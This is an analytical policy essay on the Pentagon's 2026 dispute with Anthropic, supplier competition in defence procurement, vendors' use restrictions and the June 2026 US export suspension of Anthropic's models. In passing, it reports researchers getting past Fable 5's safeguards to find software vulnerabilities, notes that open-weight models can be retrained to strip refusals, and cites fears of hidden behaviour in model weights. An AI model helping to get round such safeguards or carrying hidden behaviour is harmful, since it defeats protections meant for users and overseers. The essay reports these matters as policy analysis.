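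CCIA concludes that the court turned a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat.

The two courts reached different results under different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law. But the courts disagree about motive. Lin found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit majority did not, although Hegseth signed both designations on the same day and based them largely on the same memorandum.

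On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that an American company had received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", and that Hegseth's own words proved retaliation. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of former security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

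The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse predicted that it would agree, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and the company might still lose even if the full court takes the case.

### What the split means for the next vendor

If the rulings stand, a vendor that refuses a Pentagon term risks losing all its Pentagon business, including sales through contractors, and being labelled a national security risk. But the Pentagon can't lawfully order its contractors to drop the vendor in their other work. A company that earns nine-tenths of its revenue from military work could fail from the loss of Pentagon business alone, while a company like Anthropic, with most of its customers elsewhere, can survive it.

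The narrow ban is still worse than losing a customer. The designation bars Palantir from using Claude inside a product it sells to the Pentagon, which it could still do if the Pentagon had simply stopped buying Claude. Other agency heads have the same power under the 2018 law, so they could reimpose much of the government-wide ban one agency at a time. Each would need its own finding of risk, and Anthropic could cite Lin's ruling to argue that they were carrying out the president's unlawful order by another route.

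Delay also favours the government. The designation took effect in March, and Anthropic waited almost seven months for a ruling. In that time the Pentagon replaced nearly all of its use of Claude. If the full court sides with Anthropic in 2027, the company will regain the right to compete for Pentagon work, but other vendors' models will already be doing that work. The expected penalty for refusing therefore includes losses that a vendor will suffer even if it wins in court.

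### Whether the threat was believable

Hegseth could not carry out both of his 24 February threats, because one treated Anthropic as essential and the other as dangerous. Amodei could be sure that at least one was a bluff, but that was little comfort because either one would hurt the company.

The officials' later conduct was just as inconsistent. They kept using Claude, continued negotiating a contract and discussed Mythos with the company. Lin concluded that they could not really have feared sabotage.

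The government's defenders can reasonably answer that people often value a tool but distrust its maker, and that the more an army depends on the tool, the more that distrust matters. Six months of continued use may also have been safer than switching off Claude in the middle of a war.

Michael's offer of a deal on 4 March, the day after the designation, is harder to explain. Government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If so, a signed contract would not have reduced the risk, and Michael had no reason to want one. The D.C. Circuit majority avoided this problem by treating Anthropic's refusal of the contract term as the reason for the exclusion. That account fits the evidence better, but it also means that the Pentagon used a security law to punish the refusal.

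A vendor deciding whether to refuse needs to know whether officials will act, not what they believed. Hegseth acted within three days, even though this meant losing the only model the Pentagon had for classified work. The offer of a deal on 4 March probably made the threat more effective, because it suggested that a company could end its punishment by signing. But Anthropic could not be sure of that, because Trump had written that the government would never do business with it again, and Hegseth had called his decision final.

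## Adding suppliers: defence procurement history and the Pentagon's AI deals

A buyer with a good alternative has less need of threats. In the worked example, the incumbent's price fell from 35 to 20 when the buyer could switch cheaply to a cleared rival, so the buyer could have spent up to 15 on keeping a second source, an additional supplier that stops it from depending on the first. When switching was expensive, the price fell by only 2.5, and a second source was barely worth paying for. The Pentagon has faced the choice of whether to pay for a second source before, with jet engines, rockets and cloud computing.

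### Fighter engines

In the late 1970s the Air Force bought all the engines for its F-15 and F-16 fighters from Pratt & Whitney. The engine, the F100, wore out quickly and could stall so badly in flight that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it, a serious danger in the single-engine F-16. According to Camm's *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, the Air Force and the company could not agree on who should pay to fix the engine.

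General Electric had lost the contests to supply engines for the F-14, F-15 and F-16, which shut it out of the American fighter market. In 1975 it used its own money to build a demonstrator engine. The Air Force began paying for more work on that engine in 1979, partly because it wanted a threat to use against Pratt & Whitney. The threat worked early, and in December 1982 Pratt & Whitney offered guarantees that it had refused a few years before. The Air Force thought a competition would bring an even better deal, and in February 1984 it split its first order, buying 120 engines from General Electric and 40 from Pratt & Whitney.

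Estimates of the saving vary. In *Defense Acquisitions*, testimony for GAO, Congress's auditor, Sullivan (2007) told House subcommittees that acquisition in the first four years had cost nearly 30 per cent less than the programme's baseline estimate. In *Institute for Defense Analyses Cost Estimate*, Woolsey (2007) told the same subcommittees that engine competitions had saved 11 to 18 per cent of procurement costs. Woolsey's range is probably safer, because a baseline is a forecast, and one that was too high would exaggerate the saving.

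The engines improved too. The F100's hot section, the part exposed to the most heat, needed an overhaul after as few as 1,800 cycles of use. Both companies' new engines could run at least 4,000 cycles before an overhaul, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability*.

Camm attributes the Air Force's new power to its ability to change each company's share of the orders every year. A sole supplier can use any surprise to reopen a contract on better terms for itself, but a company that tried this now risked losing orders to its rival. General Electric won three-quarters of the first order, but in fiscal 1990 Pratt & Whitney won 138 engines to General Electric's 93, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*.

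A second supplier also costs money. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that splitting the first order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The Air Force paid the difference because it expected later savings, more responsive contractors and some protection if one factory stopped production.

The Pentagon made the opposite choice for the F-35. Sullivan estimated that a second engine would cost an extra $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion. Competition would recover that if it saved 10.3 to 12.3 per cent. Woolsey counted more of the cost of supporting two engines over their lifetimes and estimated $8.8 billion. To recover that through lower purchase prices alone, competition would have had to save 40 per cent, which Woolsey called implausible. Congress kept funding the second engine for several years, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011.

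Much of the extra cost of a second engine comes from dividing production, because each factory makes fewer engines and gains experience more slowly. A developer can copy a finished AI model for almost nothing, and it would have built the model for its commercial customers anyway. The Pentagon has to pay only for clearance, testing and integration, so a second model should be worth having far more often than a second engine. But neither engine maker asked for a say in how the Air Force used its aircraft, so the engine competition provides good evidence about price and quality but little about use restrictions.

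### Military rocket launches

From 2006 the United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, had a monopoly on launching American military and spy satellites. In March 2014 the Pentagon expected to spend about $9.5 billion on launches over the next five years, according to GAO's *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (2014). The Pentagon didn't know what any single launch cost, because its contracts mixed launch costs with other expenses. GAO (2014) concluded that officials may not have known enough to negotiate fair prices.

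In 2013 the U.S. Air Force bought 36 rocket cores from United Launch Alliance without competition. The Air Force says this bulk purchase saved a significant amount of money, but it also left fewer launches for a newcomer to win. SpaceX sued in 2014 and dropped the case in January 2015, after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition.

SpaceX also needed the Air Force to certify its Falcon 9 rocket. Certification took two years and involved 125 criteria and 700 audits, and the Air Force spent more than $60 million and assigned 150 people to it (Via Satellite, *US Air Force Certifies Falcon 9 for National Security Launches*, 2015). The Air Force certified the rocket in May 2015, ending ULA's monopoly (Shalal, *U.S. Air Force certifies SpaceX for national security launches*, 2015).

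SpaceX won its first contract under the new rules in April 2016, for $82.7 million. According to Fortune (2016), a general told reporters that this was about 40 per cent below the government's estimate for earlier missions, which implies an estimate of about $138 million. The saving of $55 million on one launch nearly covered the cost of certification. ULA had not bid for that launch, so the low price came more from SpaceX's lower costs and its wish to break into the market than from competition between two bidders. ULA lowered its prices to below $100 million a flight and planned to cut 875 jobs, about a quarter of its staff.

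In 2018 the Air Force paid SpaceX $290.6 million for three launches of the same kind of satellite, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Awards Launch Services Contracts to SpaceX and ULA*. Each launch cost about $97 million, 17 per cent more than the first such launch it bought. The rise fits Klemperer's pattern of a cheap first sale and a more expensive second one, although the requirements may also have changed.

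Competition left the Air Force with less information about launch costs. Under its old contracts, it could see ULA's costs in the company's business systems. GAO's *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* warned that the Air Force would get less of this data when it bought launches as a commercial service.

SpaceX, the newcomer, has since become the hardest supplier to replace. In April 2025 the Space Force gave it 28 of 54 planned launches, against 19 for ULA and 7 for Blue Origin. Two months later, during a quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts to the space station, but he took it back within hours. SpaceX now also owns xAI, so Pentagon officials in a dispute with the company over Grok have to consider their reliance on it for satellite launches.

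The Pentagon could copy one part of this history directly by paying for a rival's approval. With rockets, $60 million bought lasting competition because a mature rocket flies for years. But approval of an AI model covers only one version, so the Pentagon would have to keep paying to test its successors.

### One cloud contract, then four vendors

In July 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It wanted a single winner because officials thought that one provider would be simpler to manage and that holding a competition for every job would be slow.

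Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract in October 2019. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the choice, and a judge stopped the work in February 2020. The Pentagon's inspector general could not determine whether the White House had interfered, because officials refused to answer some questions on grounds of presidential privilege. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, under which the four compete for individual orders up to a shared ceiling of $9 billion.

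The single award was meant to save time, but the Pentagon went more than four years without the department-wide cloud it had asked for. A winner-takes-all contract gives the losers a strong reason to sue, and they can then delay the buyer without supplying anything. With four winners, no company loses enough to make a long lawsuit attractive.

The Pentagon's cloud contract has four suppliers, but not every office can choose freely among them, because an office that has put its data on one company's cloud has to pay to move it. AI models are easier to move than data, but the July 2025 AI awards had the same weakness. The Pentagon had signed up four suppliers when it could use only one of them for classified work.

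### Spare parts and defence mergers

TransDigm makes aircraft parts and often has no competitor for a particular part. In February 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the company had earned excess profit, defined as more than 15 per cent, on 46 of the 47 parts he reviewed. The excess totalled $16.1 million on sales of $26.2 million, and the profit on one part was 4,451 per cent. The officials who bought the parts had followed the rules. Most orders were too small to require TransDigm to provide certified cost data, and it usually declined requests for cost data. The company refunded the $16.1 million. A second audit, in December 2021, found excess profit on 105 of 107 parts.

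The Pentagon's enormous budget gave it no leverage over a firm that was the only maker of a small component. A military office may be in the same position with AI if its work depends on something only one model does well, however many vendors the department has signed. But general-purpose models can replace each other on many tasks, whereas most parts have to fit one aircraft exactly. Auditors would also struggle to repeat the TransDigm audit on an AI company. They can compare the price of a valve with the cost of making it, but nearly all the cost of a model is in developing it, and the developer spreads that over millions of customers.

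Mergers during the 1990s left a handful of large American defence contractors. Some markets lost more competitors than others, depending on which companies merged. Economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan used these differences to compare Pentagon contracts across markets in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (2020). Where concentration rose more, the Pentagon awarded a larger share of its spending without competition or after a single bid. It also moved from fixed-price contracts to cost-plus contracts, which reimburse the supplier's costs and add a fee.

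Researchers found no evidence that mergers between defence contractors significantly raised the cost of large weapons. They infer that the government's power as a buyer held prices down, since it is often the only customer. In a bilateral monopoly like this, with one buyer and one seller, the buyer can do reasonably well.

The two findings can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A weapon usually has one maker once the Pentagon has picked a design, so a merger between two contractors may change little for programmes already under way. Adding a second maker to an existing programme, as the Air Force did with engines, changes a lot. Modest price rises are also hard to detect in weapons whose costs vary so much anyway.

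The Pentagon has far less buyer power over AI companies than over weapons makers. A firm that builds fighter jets can't sell them to the public, but most of Anthropic's customers are outside the military. The department could hurt Anthropic badly only by using government powers against its non-military business. Adding suppliers therefore matters more for AI than it did for weapons, because the Pentagon has less leverage over a sole AI supplier.

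### The eight agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems.

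Press counts of the companies differ because the announcement changed during the day. The first version named seven, and the Pentagon added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner counted six and mentioned Google separately, since news of its deal had come out earlier that week. Four days later, *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) still counted seven.

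The number also overstated what the Pentagon could use that day. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies had contracts and others were still finalising the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it was paying. It also did not answer DefenseScoop's question about whether all eight companies were authorised for classified networks (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026).

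In the release, the Pentagon said it was building systems that prevent "AI vendor lock" and that American leadership depends on developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities". The second phrase reads like a reference to Anthropic, and it makes clear that the Pentagon wanted new suppliers to allow full use of their models. A fifth developer with its own list of forbidden uses would have added little to the Pentagon's leverage.

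Georgetown researcher Lauren Kahn told DefenseScoop that the agreements were "long overdue", and that Anthropic had "paved the way" for other companies by getting onto the classified networks first. If she is right, Anthropic made entry easier for its competitors, because the Pentagon had already learned by using Claude how to test a frontier model and connect it to classified software.

The Pentagon took longer than planned to add suppliers to GenAI.mil, its unclassified portal. When the portal opened with Gemini, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months, Vincent reported, and Claude was never added. By May, more than 1.3 million people had used the portal, and Gemini was still the only one of the four models on it.

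### How many real substitutes

The eight companies do different jobs, and only some of them could replace Claude.

| Company | What it mainly offers | Could it replace a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Yes |
| SpaceX | Grok, through xAI | Yes |
| Google | Gemini, and cloud hosting | Yes |
| Nvidia | Nemotron open-weight models | For some tasks |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | For some tasks, but largely untried |
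| Microsoft | Cloud hosting | No, it hosts other companies' models |
| AWS | Cloud hosting | No, it hosts other companies' models |
| Oracle | Cloud hosting | No, it hosts other companies' models |

The Pentagon therefore has three substitutes for the hardest work, all of which it had already named as suppliers in July 2025. Nvidia and Reflection are also not fully independent of each other, because Nvidia has invested in Reflection.

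Three suppliers may be enough. The earlier example assumed that a rival would sell its model at cost, but a lone rival would have no reason to do that. Its model is worth 85, costs 10 to supply and takes 5 to switch to. If talks with the incumbent failed, the buyer would have 40 without the rival, so the gain from dealing with it is 30. The two would split this equally, leaving the buyer with 55. Two equally good rivals competing to replace the incumbent would push the price down to cost, leaving the buyer with 70. The incumbent's price is 27.5 with one rival and 20 with two, so the third supplier saves the buyer 7.5. A fourth that is no better saves nothing more, although it is some insurance against another refusal.

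This assumes the models are interchangeable, but Under Secretary Emil Michael has said that ChatGPT and Grok "each have different attributes depending on the mission". If an intelligence unit needs the more careful model and a watch officer needs the quicker one, each may have only one good supplier.

Shared infrastructure is a bigger limit on the Pentagon's choices. The Pentagon has replaced Claude inside the Maven Smart System, but Maven still belongs to Palantir. The four cloud companies among the eight are the same four that share the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract.

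Adding models gives the Pentagon less protection if they all run on one platform. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three models has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. If they share a platform, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it fails or its owner falls out with the Pentagon, the chance of losing all three rises to just over 5 per cent. A fourth model would barely change that, while a second platform would reduce it a great deal. Leverage also shifts to the platform's owner, because model developers compete for a place on it.

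*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes another platform, Ask Sage, which lets users query several approved models and which the analytics company BigBear.ai bought for $250 million. Ask Sage and similar systems keep classified documents in a separate library, find the passages relevant to a question and pass them to the model. The model is not trained on the documents, mainly to stop secrets leaking from one user to another. This also makes the model easier to replace, since the buyer keeps its library when it switches models. An agency that trained a vendor's model on its own secrets would lose this advantage unless it also owned the resulting model.

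Some military buyers are designing their systems from the start so that they can replace the AI models. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, said his command was building systems that could swap between models regardless of vendor or country, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Cyber Command first received dedicated AI funding in 2026, so it had fewer existing workflows to preserve than the offices that had spent a year building on Claude.

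### Open-weight and government-owned models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't see how a customer uses its copy, switch it off or withhold it in a dispute. The customer can also retrain the model to remove refusals. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon centres on its Nemotron models, which the department can inspect and adapt. Palantir already uses them in software for US agencies, according to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*.

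Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source". He has an interest in saying so, because Nvidia sells the chips that run these models. Outsiders can examine an open model's weights and test it freely, but nobody can yet understand the weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. The Pentagon's lawyers raised that worry about Claude, and it applies at least as strongly to the "open-source made-in-China model" that Novotny said his operators might want.

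An open-weight model improves the buyer's fallback even if nobody uses it. Suppose one is worth 70 to the buyer and costs 5 to run and 10 to switch to. The buyer's fallback rises from 40 to 55, which lowers the incumbent's price from 35 to 27.5.

An open model gives the buyer less protection against a use restriction. In the fixed-price case, the buyer nets 65 from the restricted frontier model and 55 from the open one, so it accepts the restriction. It would switch only if the open model were worth more than 80. How much protection the Pentagon gets from open models therefore depends on how far they trail the best closed ones, and that gap changes with every release.

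Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was bringing several models "into the appropriate government-owned environments". The government would own the computers and networks, but vendors would still supply the models. Some press coverage in March 2026 suggested that the Pentagon was developing its own models. A summary of TechCrunch's *The Pentagon is developing alternatives to Anthropic, report says* took Stanley's statement as a commitment to independent capabilities.

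President Trump's June memorandum allows agencies to build their own models. Frontier developers spend billions of dollars a year on computing and staff, so a government model would probably be smaller and built for a particular job. Several start-ups run or financed by veterans are already working on models of this kind, according to Defense One (2026). They want models that have some knowledge of warfare, flag uncertain answers and keep working if an enemy cuts the link to the cloud. Such a model could take over some tasks from a frontier vendor, and the Pentagon could own it outright.

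### Why competition can weaken safeguards

Each added supplier makes a use restriction less likely to survive, because the buyer needs only one capable vendor willing to sell without it. If each vendor independently has a 50% chance of insisting on a particular restriction, the restriction survives half the time with one vendor but only one time in sixteen with four, because all four must insist on it.

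AI developers were loosening their restrictions before the Anthropic dispute. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until 2024, and in 2025 Google dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, according to Biddle. The companies may have been competing for government work, or they may have changed their minds about national defence. Anthropic also loosened its restrictions on most uses. All four developers' 2025 contracts mention improving models for "autonomous systems", which led Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, to doubt how firm any of their limits were. The phrase is broad enough to cover a supply drone, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had agreed to work on the weapons it later refused to support.

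By February 2026 the other developers had to choose between backing Anthropic's position and taking its place, as described in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A vendor's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose two equally good vendors compete for a contract with a profit of 10. If both keep a restriction, or both drop it, they share the contract. If only one drops it, that vendor wins the whole contract. Suppose also that each vendor would suffer a harm of 8 if the military used AI in the way the restriction forbids, whichever vendor's model it used.

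| Payoff to one vendor (illustrative) | The other vendor keeps the restriction | The other vendor drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the restriction | 5 | −8 |
| Drops the restriction | 2 | −3 |

A vendor does better to hold firm if the other does, but if the other gives way, the harm will happen anyway and it does better to take half the profit. Two vendors that trust each other can therefore keep the restriction without a formal agreement, but either will abandon it as soon as it expects the other to. Sam Altman expected a competitor to give way, telling OpenAI staff that at least one would give the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

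One vendor with a good enough model and less concern about the restriction is enough to make the others drop it. A company whose harm from dropping the restriction is below 5 drops it whatever the others do, and vendors that care a great deal then follow.

A vendor that objects to its own involvement, whatever the military does with other models, refuses even when every other vendor has agreed, because it gets 0 by refusing and loses money by joining. Anthropic's conduct fits this better. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, which makes no sense for a company that only wanted to prevent the use.

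Competition can also protect safeguards, because vendors compete for staff and customers who may punish a company for weakening them. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days of signing, after a public backlash. But this pressure works only when outsiders can see the terms, and most of the classified contracts are secret.

### Whether vendors could refuse together

The Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, could prevent the developers from solving this problem by agreeing that none will sell without the two prohibitions. US courts have been unsympathetic to competitors who say they cooperated for the public good.

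In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that a group of competitors can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful, because the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Under this ruling, AI developers could not defend an agreement to limit competition for Pentagon contracts by arguing that such competition leads to dangerous AI, even if they are right.

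*Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is closer to the Pentagon dispute, because the customer was a government. The city of Washington, D.C., paid about a hundred lawyers $20 to $30 an hour to defend poor people. In August 1983 the lawyers agreed to take no new cases until the city raised the fees, and they began refusing cases on 6 September. Within two weeks the criminal courts were close to collapse, and the city raised the rate to $35. The Supreme Court treated the boycott as price-fixing, which is illegal whatever the motive, even though many people thought the lawyers' cause was just. It also rejected the defence that the First Amendment protected the boycott as political speech, because the lawyers stood to profit.

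AI developers that jointly refused to supply unrestricted AI could point out that they were not asking for more money. A court would then probably weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, which is a more forgiving test. But dentists in Indiana failed that test in 1986, after they had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers because, they said, insurers might misread them and deny necessary treatment. The Supreme Court upheld a finding against the dentists because they had jointly withheld something their customers wanted. The developers' refusal looks similar. It would also protect each of them from losing business to a less scrupulous rival, and the law is meant to preserve that kind of competition.

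No court has ruled on a joint refusal by companies like these for purely ethical reasons, so the outcome is uncertain. The risk alone may deter them. A company can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million and claims for three times the damage it caused. The Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act, also represents the Pentagon in court.

Vendors have some lawful ways to reach a similar result. Each may refuse on its own, and several may refuse at once if they haven't agreed to. A public commitment by one company can help, because in the example each vendor holds firm if it expects the others to. The companies could also develop a technical standard for how reliable a model must be before anyone uses it in a weapon, as engineers do for other dangerous products, but agreeing not to sell models that fall short of it would bring back the legal problem.

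Competitors are also allowed to lobby the government together. The Washington lawyers would have acted legally if they had only campaigned for higher fees. AI companies can jointly ask Congress to ban mass surveillance with AI, and a ban would also bind the vendor least concerned about such surveillance.

The president could remove much of the legal risk under the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The developers could use this defence only with the consent of the government, whose uses of their models they wanted to limit.

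## Governments that depend on foreign vendors

The Pentagon could add suppliers, exclude one and threaten to compel it because all of them were American. A government that buys its models abroad has weaker tools. It can cancel a contract or ban a vendor from its own market, but it can't frighten customers in the vendor's home country or use a law like the Defense Production Act to compel a foreign company. Its orders are usually smaller too, so the vendor can more easily afford to lose them.

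A foreign vendor's government can also stop a sale that both the vendor and the buyer want, a problem the Pentagon never had. Buyers of advanced chips already knew this from American export controls, and buyers of AI models learned it in June 2026.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed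 available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models, so others could check the claim.

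India is Anthropic's second-largest market. The day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services announced a plan to train 50,000 employees on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Indian developers then lost the newest models overnight. The direct damage was probably modest, because they had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to an older Claude. The main exception was software that automatically adopts a vendor's latest model, a risk Greenberg Traurig raised with its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

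The order alarmed other governments because it made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet the order also covered its British staff. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

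The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)), but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the department lifted the controls on both models (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

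In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems itself, tell the authorities about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable models, and computing power for testing them. Washington got these concessions in talks that did not include the foreign customers who had lost service. India did seek reassurance, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) describes talks between the two governments on preventing abrupt cut-offs. But a spoken assurance wouldn't prevent the US from sending another letter.

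AI Frontiers predicted on 19 June that access would return, partly because the order kept foreign researchers at American labs from using their own labs' models. That was a good reason to expect a short ban. But the 26 June letter showed that Commerce could exempt the researchers and still keep foreign customers out, which would make a longer ban much less damaging to the United States.

### A doubtful legal basis

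Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, without public notice, that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order also covered Canadians and Indians, which makes the regulation an odd basis for it.

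It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since a user abroad sends prompts and gets answers but never receives the weights. Commerce said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, but the letter was based on the assumption that Commerce already had it. The government's best reply is that a rival could distill the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak because the export rules don't treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as releasing it.

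A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Members of Congress had also written to question the new use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

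These doubts don't help a foreign government much. The order took effect at once and ended before a court would usually have scheduled a hearing. A government that wants protection has to arrange it in advance, and how the model is delivered matters most. Fable 5 became unavailable because Anthropic and its cloud partners ran it. A copy on a foreign government's own machines would have kept working, although Anthropic would have needed a licence to send the next version. President Trump's memorandum against disabling models, issued the same month, protects only American forces.

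### France and Mistral

France has gone furthest in buying from a company under its own jurisdiction. Its defence AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum with the Paris developer Mistral in March 2025, according to France's armed forces ministry (Ministère des Armées). A three-year framework agreement followed in December 2025. It lets the armed forces and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission use Mistral's models, software and services, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). The ministry hasn't disclosed the agreement's value.

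Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that France's armed forces ministry can run the software on its own premises, but the ministry has not said outright that Mistral's models handle classified data. It could run them on the supercomputer for classified AI work that it ordered in 2024 from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange, for a fort outside Paris (Ministère des Armées). Hewlett Packard Enterprise is American, so France still depends on the United States for hardware, though a vendor could not take back a delivered computer as quickly as Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

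The work now goes beyond trials. Thierry (2026), in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, describes Mistral's models helping to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run an experimental robot unit. France has therefore reversed the usual order, using its domestic model for sensitive work and falling back on American models for anything Mistral does badly.

A ministry that builds everything around one national developer can give that developer leverage over it, a problem the Pentagon had in 2025. French officials seem to recognize this. The arms procurement agency is rewriting its contract clauses to require open architectures, which would make it easier to add AI from other companies, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

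Mistral is also a domestic vendor only for France. When Paris sought EU money for Arcadia, a command system involving Mistral, Brussels turned the request down for the time being because it considered the project too French (La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026)). A German or Polish ministry that relied on Mistral would still depend on a foreign vendor, and on Paris instead of Washington.

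### Britain and Canada

Britain has mostly signed with American companies. Its 2025 memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI set out plans to cooperate on public services and AI security, but they aren't legally binding. Its cloud contracts are firmer. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that the British intelligence agencies had chosen Amazon to host top-secret material on servers in Britain, and in 2025 the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million cloud contract with Google.

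British classified data can be stored on an American company's cloud, but a hosting contract doesn't guarantee a supply of models. Keeping the servers in Britain protects the data and makes a sudden shut-off harder, but it doesn't exempt the next model from American export licensing.

Having several American vendors gives Britain a good fallback if one of them raises its price or refuses a use, but almost none against Washington, which has power over all of them. This is the shared-platform problem from the earlier example, with a government in place of the platform. OpenAI was affected in June as well as Anthropic. Axios reported that OpenAI had just been through government reviews of its model that it called unsustainable.

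A cut-off aimed at Britain is still unlikely, because the two countries' intelligence services work closely together. Britain also has some bargaining power, because much of the world's capacity for testing frontier models is there. But the June order shows that Britain could lose access by accident, through a dispute it has no part in.

Canada has its own AI developer, Cohere, based in Toronto. In 2024 the government promised it up to C$240 million for computing, and in August 2025 the two signed a memorandum to explore using Cohere's models in the public service. The memorandum was not a purchase and did not provide for classified work. Cohere designs its models for businesses that want to run them privately. This also suits governments, but the models trail the best American ones.

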